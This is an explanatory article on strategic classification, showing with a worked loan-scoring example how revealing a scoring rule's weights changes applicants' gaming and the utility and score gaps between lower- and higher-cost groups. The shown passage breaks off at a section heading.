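# Revealing a scoring rule: how transparency affects gaming and the gaps between groups

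## How can a decision-maker control what people know about its scoring rule?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a number. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, employers to score job candidates, and welfare agencies to score claimants. People who know something about the formula often change the facts it measures. Strategic learning is the study of rules whose subjects respond this way. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its present form by modelling scoring as a game between Jury, who publishes a rule, and Contestant, who can change the facts, with some effort or expense, before Jury applies it. The model assumes that Contestant knows the rule exactly.

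Real applicants seldom know that much. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) traces the assumption that they do to the branch of game theory that the early papers borrowed, where the player who moves first announces a strategy to everyone. In practice, a bank or an agency starts out as the only party that has the formula, and it can choose how much to reveal.

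### A loan score and two ways to raise it

Take a bank that scores loan applicants on two features. One is their repayment record. The other is unused credit, meaning the part of their credit card limits that they leave untouched. The bank measures both on a standard scale and computes

score = 1 × repayment + 0.5 × unused credit.

The score is linear, so one more unit of repayment always adds one point and one more unit of unused credit adds half a point, whoever the applicant is. We write the weights as a list, θ∗ = (1, 0.5). The bank is invented, but *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) uses these weights in its illustrations.

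A higher score brings a loan or a lower interest rate, so an applicant who knows the weights has a reason to raise both features. She can pay every bill on time for a year, which raises her repayment figure and makes her a safer borrower. This is improvement, because changing the feature makes her better qualified. She can also open two new cards and never use them, which raises her unused credit without changing how likely she is to repay. This is gaming, because only the score has changed. Podimata distinguishes causal features, where a change affects the person's real qualification, from proxies, which are only correlated with it. Hardt and colleagues' example of a proxy is the number of books in a household, which predicts how well a child does at school. Parents who learn that an admissions office counts books can buy more without reading them.

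Gaming in this sense is not fraud, and qualified people do it too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, point out that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to raise their scores. A bank cannot always tell gaming from a real improvement in someone's finances, because unused credit rises both when people pay down a card balance and when they open cards they don't use.

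Whether an action raises a score depends on the rule. The German credit bureau SCHUFA gives up to 117 points to people who have made no recent applications for bank accounts or credit cards, and none to people who have made three or more in twelve months. Applying for a credit card and leaving it unused in a drawer would therefore backfire there.

### The order of play

The models share a sequence, which for the loan looks like this:

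1. The bank fixes its scoring rule and decides what to reveal about it.
2. Applicants receive the disclosure and combine it with whatever they already believed.
3. Each applicant decides how far to change each feature, setting the points she expects against the cost.
4. The bank applies its true rule to the changed features.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers respond to it. Applicants act on their beliefs about the weights in step 3, but the bank scores them with the real weights in step 4. Disclosure matters because it can narrow or widen the difference between those beliefs and the real weights.

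Papers differ in how much freedom they give the decision-maker in step 1. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) fixes the rule and lets the decision-maker choose only what to disclose. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) lets it choose both the rule and the disclosure, within limits set by a regulator. In both papers, the decision-maker may withhold information, but whatever it announces must be consistent with the true rule.

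### How far one applicant goes

Start with a single feature. Let w be its weight and d the amount by which the applicant changes it, so that the change adds w × d points. Suppose the change costs her (a/2) × d², in the same units as the points. The square makes each further step dearer than the last one, and a measures how expensive the feature is for her in particular. Her net gain is

w·d − (a/2)·d².

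A small further step adds points at the rate w and adds cost at the rate a·d. While a·d is below w the step pays for itself. She stops where the two are equal, at

d = w/a.

She has then gained w²/a points at a cost of w²/(2a). Half of what she wins in score goes on winning it.

Because the score is linear, an applicant with a poor record makes the same change as one with a good record. But when a decision-maker only accepts or rejects, as in Hardt and colleagues' game, people who already pass change nothing, and the rest change only if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort of the easiest change that would get them accepted.

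Now give the bank two groups of applicants. People in the lower-cost group have savings, so a bad month does not make them miss a bill, and other banks readily give them cards. People in the higher-cost group have no such cushion. Avasarala and colleagues' illustration sets a at 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second in the lower-cost group, and at 4 and 3 in the higher-cost group. If everyone knows the weights, the formula gives these changes:

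| | Repayment (w = 1) | Unused credit (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-cost group | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |
| Higher-cost group | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 |

With many features, each group has a cost matrix A, and the same reasoning gives a list of changes, Δx = A⁻¹θ∗. Nonzero entries off the diagonal of A would mean that changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. The loan example has no such entries, so the one-feature formula applies to each feature separately.

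This assumes the applicant knows w. If she believes the weight is v, she changes the feature by v/a at a cost of v²/(2a), but the bank credits her with w × v/a points. Suppose a lower-cost applicant has heard that unused credit counts for 1.5, when it really counts for 0.5. She adds 1.5 units, which costs her 1.125 and earns her 0.75, so she would have done better to ignore the score. In general, her net gain is (v/a) × (w − v/2), which is negative when she believes the weight is more than twice its true size. This threshold is the same for both groups because a does not affect the sign. But the loss is larger for people who can change their features at lower cost, because they change them more in response to the same mistaken belief.

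### What the bank can reveal

The bank's influence over v comes through its disclosure, which can take several forms.

| Form of disclosure | What the bank in the example would tell applicants |
|---|---|
| Full weights | Repayment counts 1 and unused credit counts 0.5 |
| Names of factors | We look at repayment and unused credit |
| Range of weights | Unused credit counts between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Set of possible rules | We will use one of these three formulas |
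| Past decisions | These were the features and scores of earlier applicants |
| Reasons for a refusal | The main reason we turned you down was unused credit |
| Noisy description | Unused credit counts roughly 0.7 |

SCHUFA, which produces a major German credit score, long kept its formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022). According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a bank's guide for customers, the secrecy ended on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA now scores people from 100 to 999 on twelve criteria, with points that anyone can add up. For the age of a person's oldest bank contract, it gives 0 points in the first three months, 12 after a year, 49 after ten years and 69 after twenty. Someone with no such contract gets 18 points. Only someone with the full table of points could work out that a person who gets a first credit card loses 18 points on this criterion and needs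 more than a year to win them back.

Even so, publishing a score's weights does not ensure that people know them. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that advice centres heard between March and May 2026. Some people could not find out which factors had lowered their score, even after asking. Others felt forced to plan ordinary decisions, such as changing providers, around the score, and passed up cheaper contracts to protect it. vzbv cautions that these are striking individual cases and cannot show how common such experiences are.

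The US mortgage company Fannie Mae names the factors its automated underwriting system considers, in *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), without giving their weights. A borrower can learn that a large down payment helps and that using much of a credit card limit hurts, but not how much one offsets the other.

The closest real example of disclosing a range of weights is disclosing approximate ones. FICO, whose credit scores most US lenders use, describes payment history as "approximately 35%" of its score and the amounts a person owes as approximately 30%. These figures are less precise than they look, because the importance of a category may vary from person to person, according to *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, a page on the company's consumer site.

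American borrowers also face a set of possible rules. FICO explains that lenders may use different versions of its score and that some use another kind of score, so an applicant may not know which formula will apply to her. Hikri and Rosenfeld imagine an employer that creates this uncertainty on purpose. It announces that the interview will test either problem-solving or algorithmic fundamentals, so candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both.

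Cohen and colleagues show that several kinds of partial disclosure amount to announcing a set of possible rules. If the bank announces only that unused credit has a weight of 0.5, it has in effect announced the set of all rules with that weight. Listing the most important features or promising not to use race or gender also defines a set of rules.

A decision-maker has least control over what people learn from its past decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme and colleagues model people who never see the rule and estimate it from data they can observe. Consumers do something similar on a small scale when they follow FICO's advice to look for the cause of a change in their score by comparing the main factors behind it before and after. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that secrecy is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct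 them from outcomes. Even if a bank publishes nothing, its applicants can learn from rumours and other people's results.

People who are refused learn the reasons individually, after the decision. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, expects lenders to give the main reasons for turning someone down, and considers listing more than four unlikely to help. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

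A decision-maker can release a noisy description of its rule, which conveys the rule with some error. In 2022 SCHUFA released an online simulator that turns the answers to seven questions into a rough credit rating, and users can change an answer to test its effect. In Avasarala and colleagues' model, applicants see the true weights plus random error of size σ, which the decision-maker can set to zero for full disclosure or to any higher value. The model simplifies what real bureaus do, since the simulator's error comes from leaving things out rather than from chance, but it lets a single number control disclosure.

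### Measuring who gains and who pays

To say whether a disclosure widens the distance between groups, one needs a measure of that distance. Let Δx₁ be the changes that a member of the lower-cost group makes and Δx₂ the changes of someone in the higher-cost group. Multiplying each change by its true weight and adding up gives the points gained, written θ∗ᵀΔx. The score gap is the difference between the average gains, with E standing for the average:

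score gap = E[θ∗ᵀΔx₁] − E[θ∗ᵀΔx₂].

With the weights fully public, the lower-cost group gains 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points and the higher-cost group gains about 0.33. The score gap, which is the lower-cost group's gain minus the higher-cost group's, is therefore about 0.42.

The utility gap makes the same comparison after subtracting what each side spent:

utility gap = E[θ∗ᵀΔx₁ − ½Δx₁ᵀA₁Δx₁] − E[θ∗ᵀΔx₂ − ½Δx₂ᵀA₂Δx₂].

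Responding uses up half of each group's gain, which leaves 0.375 and about 0.17, a utility gap of about 0.21. Avasarala and colleagues omit the ½ where they define this measure but include it in their cost function and their theorems. Without it, every applicant would have a net gain of exactly zero under full disclosure. Both gaps count only what people gain by responding, so they exclude any difference in the groups' initial scores.

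Social burden, which Milli and colleagues introduced, looks at qualified people and at a yes-or-no decision. Write f(x) = 1 when the bank accepts someone with features x, c(x, x′) for the cost of moving from x to x′, and y = 1 for applicants who would in fact repay. Then

social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1 ].

Social burden is the average minimum cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, counting zero for those who already pass. Suppose a creditworthy applicant falls half a point short of the bank's cut-off and can change only her repayment figure. Raising it by 0.5 costs 0.25 in the lower-cost group and 0.5 in the higher-cost group. Milli and colleagues count this cost even when it is so high that she would not make the change.

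When applicants know only a set of possible rules, Hikri and Rosenfeld define the burden on them as what it takes to pass every rule in the set. Adding a rule to the set can therefore raise the burden but never lower it.

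## Why does a fully published rule help some groups more than others?

If the bank publishes its weights and every applicant understands them, both groups raise their scores, but the lower-cost group raises its scores more. In the loan example, it gains 0.75 points and the other group gains about 0.33.

### The gap under full publication

An applicant who knows the weights makes the changes Δx = A⁻¹θ∗, where A is her group's cost matrix. Multiplying these by the weights gives the points she gains, θ∗ᵀA⁻¹θ∗. Her cost is ½(A⁻¹θ∗)ᵀA(A⁻¹θ∗), which simplifies to ½θ∗ᵀA⁻¹θ∗, so half of the points go on winning them however many features there are. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's gives

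score gap = θ∗ᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)θ∗,

and the utility gap is half of that. In the loan example, repayment contributes 1² × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.25 to the score gap and unused credit contributes 0.5² × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.167. Unused credit has only half the weight of repayment but produces 40% of the gap, because the higher-cost group pays three times as much to change it and only twice as much to change repayment. If the bank swapped the two weights, the gap would rise to 0.73. Weights also enter the formula squared, so doubling both of them would quadruple the gap.

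Avasarala and colleagues assume that A₂ − A₁ is positive definite, which means any combination of changes costs the higher-cost group more. Then A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹ is also positive definite, so the gap between the groups is above zero for every rule except one that gives all features zero weight.

The group that finds it harder to change its features still benefits from knowing the rule. As Avasarala and colleagues point out, full knowledge is the best case for each group, because an applicant's net gain is largest when her beliefs about the weights are correct. The gap opens because the other group can do more with that knowledge.

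### What guarding against gaming costs qualified people

The worry about unequal costs goes back to two papers presented at the same conference in January 2019, Milli and colleagues' work on social burden and *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018). Both count more than money as a cost. Hu and colleagues include the time and information a person needs, and the fact that the same fee is a greater burden for a poorer person. Milli and colleagues give the example of universities that gave new parents of either sex an extra year before the tenure decision. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew, and the suggested reason is that women did more of the child care while men got more research done.

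Both papers study a yes-or-no decision, where the bank can respond to gaming by raising its cut-off. If applicants couldn't change how likely they look to repay, the most accurate rule would accept everyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.5. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and looking 0.1 more likely to repay costs 0.4. Anyone who starts at 0.25 or above can then reach 0.5 at a cost of no more than 1, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the bank lends to many people who will probably default. Its best reply is to raise the cut-off to 0.75, the highest that someone starting at 0.5 can reach for a cost of 1. The bank then accepts only people who start at 0.5 or above. But an applicant who starts at 0.6 now has to spend 0.6 to be accepted, when the old cut-off required no gaming.

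Milli and colleagues prove more generally that any cut-off more accurate for the bank than 0.5 also raises the social burden.

They then compare two groups whose qualified members have the same features, but one group's costs are κ times the other's. The difference in social burden is (κ − 1) times the lower-cost group's burden, so it grows whenever the cut-off rises. With κ = 2, our applicant at 0.6 would have to spend 1.2 to get a loan worth 1 to her. She therefore leaves her features unchanged, and the bank turns her down even though she would probably have repaid.

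The difference also grows with the cut-off when it is equally hard for both groups to raise their scores, but qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified than those of the other. For example, an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications will underrate careful applicants who are not native speakers.

To test this on credit, Milli and colleagues took 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted as a default any failure to pay a debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. Among people who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount and raised the cut-off from 0 to 100. As the cut-off rose, the gap in social burden between black and white borrowers widened. It widened faster when points cost more, and faster still when they cost black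 borrowers more than white borrowers.

The exercise uses real scores but invented figures for what it takes to gain a point, and nobody observed whether anyone tried to gain one. So it supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size.

When the measure is the net gain of qualified people instead of their social burden, the higher-cost group still comes out behind, but the difference does not necessarily widen as the cut-off rises. If nobody can reach the cut-off, both groups gain nothing and the difference is zero.

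### Which mistakes fall on which group

Hu and colleagues look at the bank's errors. In one of their examples, people have a single feature between 0 and 1. Raising it by one unit would cost 3 in the lower-cost group and 4 in the higher-cost group, and acceptance is worth 1. Lower-cost people are truly qualified from 0.4 upwards and higher-cost people from 0.3. The thresholds differ to allow for measures, such as US college admission tests, that understate a disadvantaged group's qualifications.

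Nobody spends more than 1, so lower-cost applicants can raise their scores by up to 1/3 and higher-cost applicants by up to 1/4. A cut-off of 0.733 would sort the lower-cost group perfectly, and 0.55 would do so for the higher-cost group. The bank has to publish one cut-off for everybody, so it chooses one between these two. Going below 0.55 would admit unqualified people from both groups, and going above 0.733 would reject qualified people from both. A cut-off of 0.64 admits lower-cost people with starting scores from about 0.31 to 0.4, who are unqualified, and rejects higher-cost people with starting scores from 0.3 to 0.39, who are qualified.

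The bank wrongly accepts some lower-cost people and wrongly rejects some higher-cost people, however it weighs the two kinds of mistake. The difference in costs is enough to cause these errors, even if the groups have identical standards of qualification. Hu and colleagues prove the same result for several features when costs are linear.

Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, calculates the mismatch when the score is linear and costs are quadratic, as in the loan example. If acceptance is worth 1, an applicant can add up to √(2θ∗ᵀA⁻¹θ∗) points before the cost exceeds that value. This limit is 1.22 points for the lower-cost group and 0.82 for the higher-cost group. A published cut-off of 2 is therefore equivalent to a cut-off of 0.78 on the lower-cost group's original scores and 1.18 on the higher-cost group's.

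Bong's own example is an agency that offers a credit-building programme to people it expects to benefit. Applicants can alter their credit records, but this does not change how much the programme would help them. If everyone can add the same number of points, the agency can raise its cut-off by that number and admit exactly the right people. If one group can add 0.90 and the other, which finds it harder to alter its records, can add only 0.35, no single cut-off is right for both. Raising the cut-off by 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but people in the second group then need an expected benefit of 0.55 to get in, so those who would benefit by less miss out. A compromise increase of 0.625 is too lenient for the first group and too strict for the second, by 0.275 in each case. The harm depends on how many people fall in the range where the cut-off is wrong.

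A separate cut-off for each group would eliminate the error. Hu and colleagues rule it out because decision-makers can rarely treat people differently by group, especially when the law protects the group.

### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the higher-cost group's costs, a natural remedy for unequal costs, can backfire. Their main example has two groups of equal size, with starting features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving from x to y costs the lower-cost group (8√y + y) − (8√x + x) and the higher-cost group 12√y − 12√x. The thresholds for being truly qualified are again 0.4 and 0.3, and the bank weighs both kinds of error equally.

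Without a subsidy, the bank narrowly prefers a cut-off of 0.398 to one of 0.546. The lower cut-off sorts the higher-cost group perfectly but wrongly accepts 12.8% of the lower-cost group. The higher one sorts the lower-cost group perfectly but wrongly rejects 13.0% of the higher-cost group.

If the bank pays 44% of the higher-cost group's costs, these applicants can raise their scores further, and a cut-off of 0.546 wrongly rejects only 4.8% of them. The example counts the money spent on the subsidy at three quarters of its value. Even with that added, the bank's total loss is equivalent to an error rate of about 10.5%, compared with 12.8% without the subsidy, so the bank offers the subsidy and raises the cut-off.

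| | No subsidy | Bank pays 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Lower-cost people wrongly accepted | 12.8% | none |
| Higher-cost people wrongly rejected | none | 4.8% |
| Cost to a higher-cost applicant starting at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Cost to a lower-cost applicant starting at 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |

The bank used to judge every higher-cost applicant correctly, but it now rejects the qualified ones who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Those who still get in by changing their feature pay more than before, because the subsidy doesn't fully offset the higher cut-off. Unqualified applicants in the lower-cost group are no longer accepted, and its members get no subsidy and pay more to pass. The bank gains, but no applicant in either group is better off.

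The proof shows that such cases exist, not how common or serious they are. In another of the paper's examples, the bank treats wrongful rejection as twice as bad as wrongful acceptance, pays only 0.6% of the costs and moves its cut-off from 0.55 to 0.552. Both groups lose again, but by very little. The damage also depends on the bank being free to tighten its rule once the subsidy exists. Hu and colleagues note that a decision-maker who keeps judging people the same way avoids the problem.

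More recent work on subsidies supports that reading. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) study a bank that can tell rejected applicants how to improve, for example by paying off debt. They find that subsidising these improvements lowers the cost of getting accepted and reduces unfairness between groups. Their model differs from the 2019 example in two ways. The bank's rule stays fixed, so the bank cannot respond by raising its cut-off, and the subsidy pays for changes that make people better borrowers. A government or other third party could fund the subsidy, which would also keep it separate from the bank's interests.

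### Other remedies and what they cost

The usual fairness tests do not reliably detect a gap in social burden between groups. One common test checks whether a rule accepts the same share of qualified people in each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) shows that a rule can pass this test and still leave a large gap in social burden. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of qualified people in both groups. If the other 20% fall just short of the cut-off in one group and far short in the other, the second group's burden will be much larger.

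A decision-maker could instead try to give both groups equal reason to make the changes it wants to encourage. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, calculate how much accuracy this loses. Using census data split by age, country and education, they find that the loss is largest when the groups differ most in the features the decision-maker wants people to improve. In the loan example, this would happen if the bank wanted to reward repayment and a higher-cost group found repayment especially hard.

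In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who choose whether to behave well, for instance by complying with a rule, which is harder for some groups than others. The decision-maker can get both groups to behave alike by attaching larger rewards or penalties to the same decision for one group. It can then give them equal error rates and make a favourable decision mean the same thing for both. For a lender, this might mean charging two approved applicants different interest rates because of their group, so the unequal treatment is in the consequences of the decision rather than the decision itself.

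Cut-offs also lead to different results for nearly identical people in the same group. With a cut-off of 0.75 in the earlier example, an applicant who starts at 0.50 spends 1 and gets the loan. An applicant who starts at 0.49 would have to spend 1.04, so she spends nothing and the bank rejects her. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed cut-off in the relevant range creates a jump like this. They smooth out the jump by drawing the cut-off at random, and show how to find the most accurate way to do this. Their calculation averages people's responses to each possible cut-off, as though people learned the drawn cut-off before acting.

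### What everyone has to know

That last assumption is an extreme form of one that most of these results share. The baseline formulas assume that every applicant knows the exact weights, and Milli and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Bong assume that people respond to the exact rule. Hu and colleagues also assume that the bank knows both groups' costs. In more recent papers, Chen and colleagues instead assume that people copy applicants who got in, and Efthymiou and colleagues assume that people estimate the rule from the results of others in their group.

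Milli and colleagues themselves doubted the assumption that people know a rule perfectly from the start. They write that people learn to game a rule over time, as self-published romance authors did when they traded tips about Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups. They suggest that a decision-maker raise its cut-off gradually as this knowledge spreads.

Milli and colleagues also treat lack of information as a kind of cost. Many high-achieving students from poor families never apply to selective colleges, although financial aid would often make these colleges cheaper for them. Milli and colleagues take this as a sign that such students face higher costs of adapting. But lack of information and cost work differently in the formula Δx = A⁻¹θ∗. Doubling every cost halves every change and leaves the mix the same, while a mistaken belief about the rule replaces θ∗ and can lead people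 to change the wrong features.

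## How does the gap between groups change as the rule is revealed more precisely?

When a bank describes its weights only roughly, applicants form mistaken ideas of them. These mistakes hurt both groups but hurt the lower-cost group more, so the utility gap is smaller than under full publication. If the description is rough enough, the gap closes or reverses. Avasarala and colleagues derive this for groups that differ only in their cost of changing features. With the same weights and costs as before, full publication gives the lower-cost group a net gain of 0.375 and the higher-cost group 0.167, a utility gap of 0.208.

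### A disclosure with adjustable error

In the model, each applicant receives

S = θ∗ + σZ,

where Z is a list of independent random draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each weight. The bank chooses σ, which is the typical size of the error in each weight. With σ = 0.3, about two thirds of applicants hear that unused credit counts somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, when it really counts 0.5. With a very large σ the disclosure contains almost no information.

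The formula builds on a model in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), where the noise instead represents people's imperfect responses to a rule. In that model, a decision-maker would have to estimate σ by gathering information about those people. Real applicants probably make such errors too, in which case publishing the exact weights would not reduce σ to zero.

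### What a mistaken belief costs

An applicant who believes that a feature's weight is v, when it is really w, has a net gain of (v/a) × (w − v/2), as before. If we write her belief as v = w + e, where e is her error, this becomes

w²/(2a) − e²/(2a).

An applicant who knows the weight gains w²/(2a), and one who misjudges it by e gains e²/(2a) less. The loss is the same whether she overestimates or underestimates the weight. If she overestimates it, she makes changes that aren't worthwhile, and if she underestimates it, she passes up some that are.

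The same holds with several features. An applicant with the belief θ∗ + e changes her features by A⁻¹(θ∗ + e). Her points minus her costs are

θ∗ᵀA⁻¹(θ∗ + e) − ½(θ∗ + e)ᵀA⁻¹(θ∗ + e).

When we multiply this out, the terms that contain both θ∗ and e cancel. Averaging over everyone in a group leaves

expected net gain = ½θ∗ᵀA⁻¹θ∗ − ½E[eᵀA⁻¹e].

Avasarala and colleagues calculate expected points and expected costs separately, but all their results on the utility gap also follow from this identity, which doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed.

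The same error costs the lower-cost group more. Being wrong by 0.5 about unused credit costs a lower-cost applicant 0.125 and a higher-cost applicant 0.042. Writing D for A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹, and assuming that both groups make the same errors on average,

utility gap = ½(θ∗ᵀDθ∗ − E[eᵀDe]).

D is positive definite, so any error reduces this number. But it reaches zero only if the errors are as large on average as the weights, with both measured using D.

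### People who take the disclosure at face value

Naive people believe whatever figures they receive, so their error is σZ. The average of eᵀA⁻¹e is then σ² times the trace of A⁻¹, written Tr, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. This gives the formula that Avasarala and colleagues prove:

utility gap = ½[θ∗ᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)θ∗ − σ²(Tr A₁⁻¹ − Tr A₂⁻¹)].

In the loan example, the traces are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the lower-cost group and 0.25 + 0.333 = 0.583 for the higher-cost group. The gap is therefore 0.208 − 0.458σ².

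| σ | Net gain, lower-cost group | Net gain, higher-cost group | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 0.674 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.250 |

The gap between the groups is zero at σ ≈ 0.674. Above that value, the lower-cost group does worse than the higher-cost group, and the difference grows without limit as σ increases. Members of the lower-cost group would on average have done better to ignore the score once σ reaches about 0.71, and members of the higher-cost group once it reaches about 0.76.

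When the error is 0.674, it is larger than the weight of unused credit, and almost one applicant in four hears that unused credit lowers the score.

The score gap doesn't change as the rule is revealed more precisely. Suppose one lower-cost applicant hears that unused credit counts 1.1 and another hears −0.1. The first adds 1.1 units and the second gives up 0.1, so on average they add 0.5 units and gain 0.25 points, the same as if they knew the weight. But their average cost is 0.305, compared with 0.125 if they knew the weight, because costs rise with the square of the change. In general, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average points but raise the average cost, so the score gap is about 0.417 for every σ, as it is under full publication. At σ = 0.674, a lower-cost applicant has an average cost of 0.716 and gains an average of 0.75 points.

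When the utility gap is zero, the lower-cost group still gets higher scores and therefore better loans, but the effort of gaining the extra points cancels almost all of their benefit.

These figures are averages over many separate errors. Avasarala and colleagues also show that individual results spread out more as σ grows. If the bank published one noisy description for everybody, all applicants would share the same error. The utility gap at σ = 0.674 would still average zero over many such announcements, but in any single announcement it would typically differ from zero by about 0.23, which is more than the gap under full publication.

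The paper's definition of the utility gap omits a factor of ½ in both the preprint and the published conference version. Without this factor, the formula would reduce to −σ²(Tr A₁⁻¹ − Tr A₂⁻¹).

### People who weigh the disclosure against what they already believed

Bayesian people have a prior, a belief about the weights from before the disclosure. In the model it is a normal distribution with mean θ0 and spread γ in each weight, and this section gives both groups the same one. After the disclosure, their best estimate of the weights is

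θ0 + β(S − θ0), with β = γ²/(γ² + σ²).

β is the weight applicants give the disclosure. It is 1 when the disclosure is exact and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. For example, an applicant with γ = 2 who receives a disclosure with σ = 1 gives it a weight of 0.8. If she expected unused credit to count for nothing and is now told 0.7, she revises her estimate to 0.56.

**The score gap.** Because the errors cancel out in the points, only the average belief matters, which is (1 − β)θ0 + βθ∗. The score gap is therefore

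(1 − β)θ0ᵀDθ∗ + βθ∗ᵀDθ∗.

The score gap is a weighted average of the gap when the bank discloses nothing, θ0ᵀDθ∗, and the gap under full publication, θ∗ᵀDθ∗. As the disclosure gets vaguer, the score gap moves steadily from the full-publication value to the no-disclosure value. If people expect every weight to be zero, they do nothing without a disclosure, so the score gap falls from 0.417 to zero.

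But vagueness can also widen the score gap. Suppose people think repayment counts 0.5 and unused credit counts 2. If the bank says nothing, everyone puts too much effort into unused credit, where the lower-cost group has its biggest advantage, and the score gap is 0.79. The utility gap is −0.57, because the lower-cost group wastes much more effort. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions, and a bank has to decide which one it cares about.

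Avasarala and colleagues expect the widening to be uncommon. They prove that it can't happen when θ0ᵀDθ0 is no larger than θ∗ᵀDθ∗, which roughly means that people don't overestimate the weights overall. They also show that the score gap reaches zero at some finite σ only if θ0ᵀDθ∗ is negative. This requires people to start out with a largely backwards idea of the rule, such as believing that unused credit counts against them.

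**The utility gap.** A Bayesian applicant's error has two sources. One is what remains of her original mistake, (1 − β)(θ0 − θ∗), and the other is the noise she has taken on board, βσZ. Putting both into the identity gives

utility gap = ½[G − (1 − β)²K − β²σ²m],

where

- G = θ∗ᵀDθ∗ measures the size of the rule;
- K = (θ∗ − θ0)ᵀD(θ∗ − θ0) measures how far people's first guess was from the truth;
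- m = Tr A₁⁻¹ − Tr A₂⁻¹.

In the loan example, G is 0.417 and m is 0.917.

As σ rises, people fall back on their first guess, so the cost of their original mistake keeps growing. The cost of the noise grows and then shrinks, because people eventually stop listening to a disclosure that is mostly noise. Which effect dominates depends on whether γ is above the threshold

γc = √(2K/m).

If γ is at or below γc, the utility gap falls steadily as the disclosure gets vaguer. If γ is above γc, the gap falls to a lowest point at

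σmin = γ/√(1 − γc²/γ²)

and then rises again. With no disclosure at all, it ends up at ½(G − K) in both cases.

Suppose people expect all weights to be zero, θ0 = (0, 0), but are very unsure, with γ = 2. Then K equals G and γc is about 0.95, so the gap falls and then rises as the rule is revealed more precisely.

| σ | Net gain, lower-cost group | Net gain, higher-cost group | Utility gap | Score gap |
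|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.392 |
| 0.77 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.363 |
| 1 | −0.120 | −0.027 | −0.093 | 0.333 |
| 2.28 | −0.482 | −0.173 | −0.309 | 0.182 |
| 10 | −0.083 | −0.031 | −0.052 | 0.016 |
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utility gap reaches its lowest value, −0.309, at σ ≈ 2.28. The lower-cost group is behind at that point, and the groups are further apart than under full publication, so it isn't the fairest point. Both groups are also worse off than if the bank had disclosed nothing, because people with this prior would then leave their features alone and lose nothing.

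People who reason correctly can still end up worse off by using what they are told about the rule, because their prior is far too vague for this one. With γ = 2, an applicant thinks a weight of 3 or −3 is quite possible, so she largely believes an extreme figure when she hears one. The weights are in fact small, so she would have done better to keep her first guess of zero.

The threshold γc measures this kind of misplaced doubt. If people's uncertainty were justified, K would on average equal γ²m. γ exceeds γc exactly when K is less than half of γ²m, so the gap dips and recovers when people's first guess is much better than they think it is. If we average over all the rules that people consider possible, the dip disappears, and the utility gap falls steadily with σ and never drops below zero.

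If people start with a better guess of the weights, the utility gap can change sign twice as the rule is revealed less precisely. Suppose they expect half the true weights, θ0 = (0.5, 0.25), and γ is again 2. The gap is zero at σ ≈ 0.77, negative from there to σ ≈ 5.97, and positive beyond that, reaching 0.156 with no disclosure. Avasarala and colleagues point out that a decision-maker whose disclosure falls in the negative range can't easily tell whether to reveal more or less. They prove that the gap always crosses zero twice if the first guess is better than assuming zero weights and γ is large enough (above 1.31 in this example).

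With a narrower prior, where people expect zero weights and γ is 0.5, the utility gap shrinks from 0.208 to 0.128 at σ = 0.5 and 0.057 at σ = 1, and it never becomes negative. It still shrinks only because both groups gain less. At σ = 1, the lower-cost group's net gain is 0.105 and the higher-cost group's is 0.048.

### The objection to closing the gap this way

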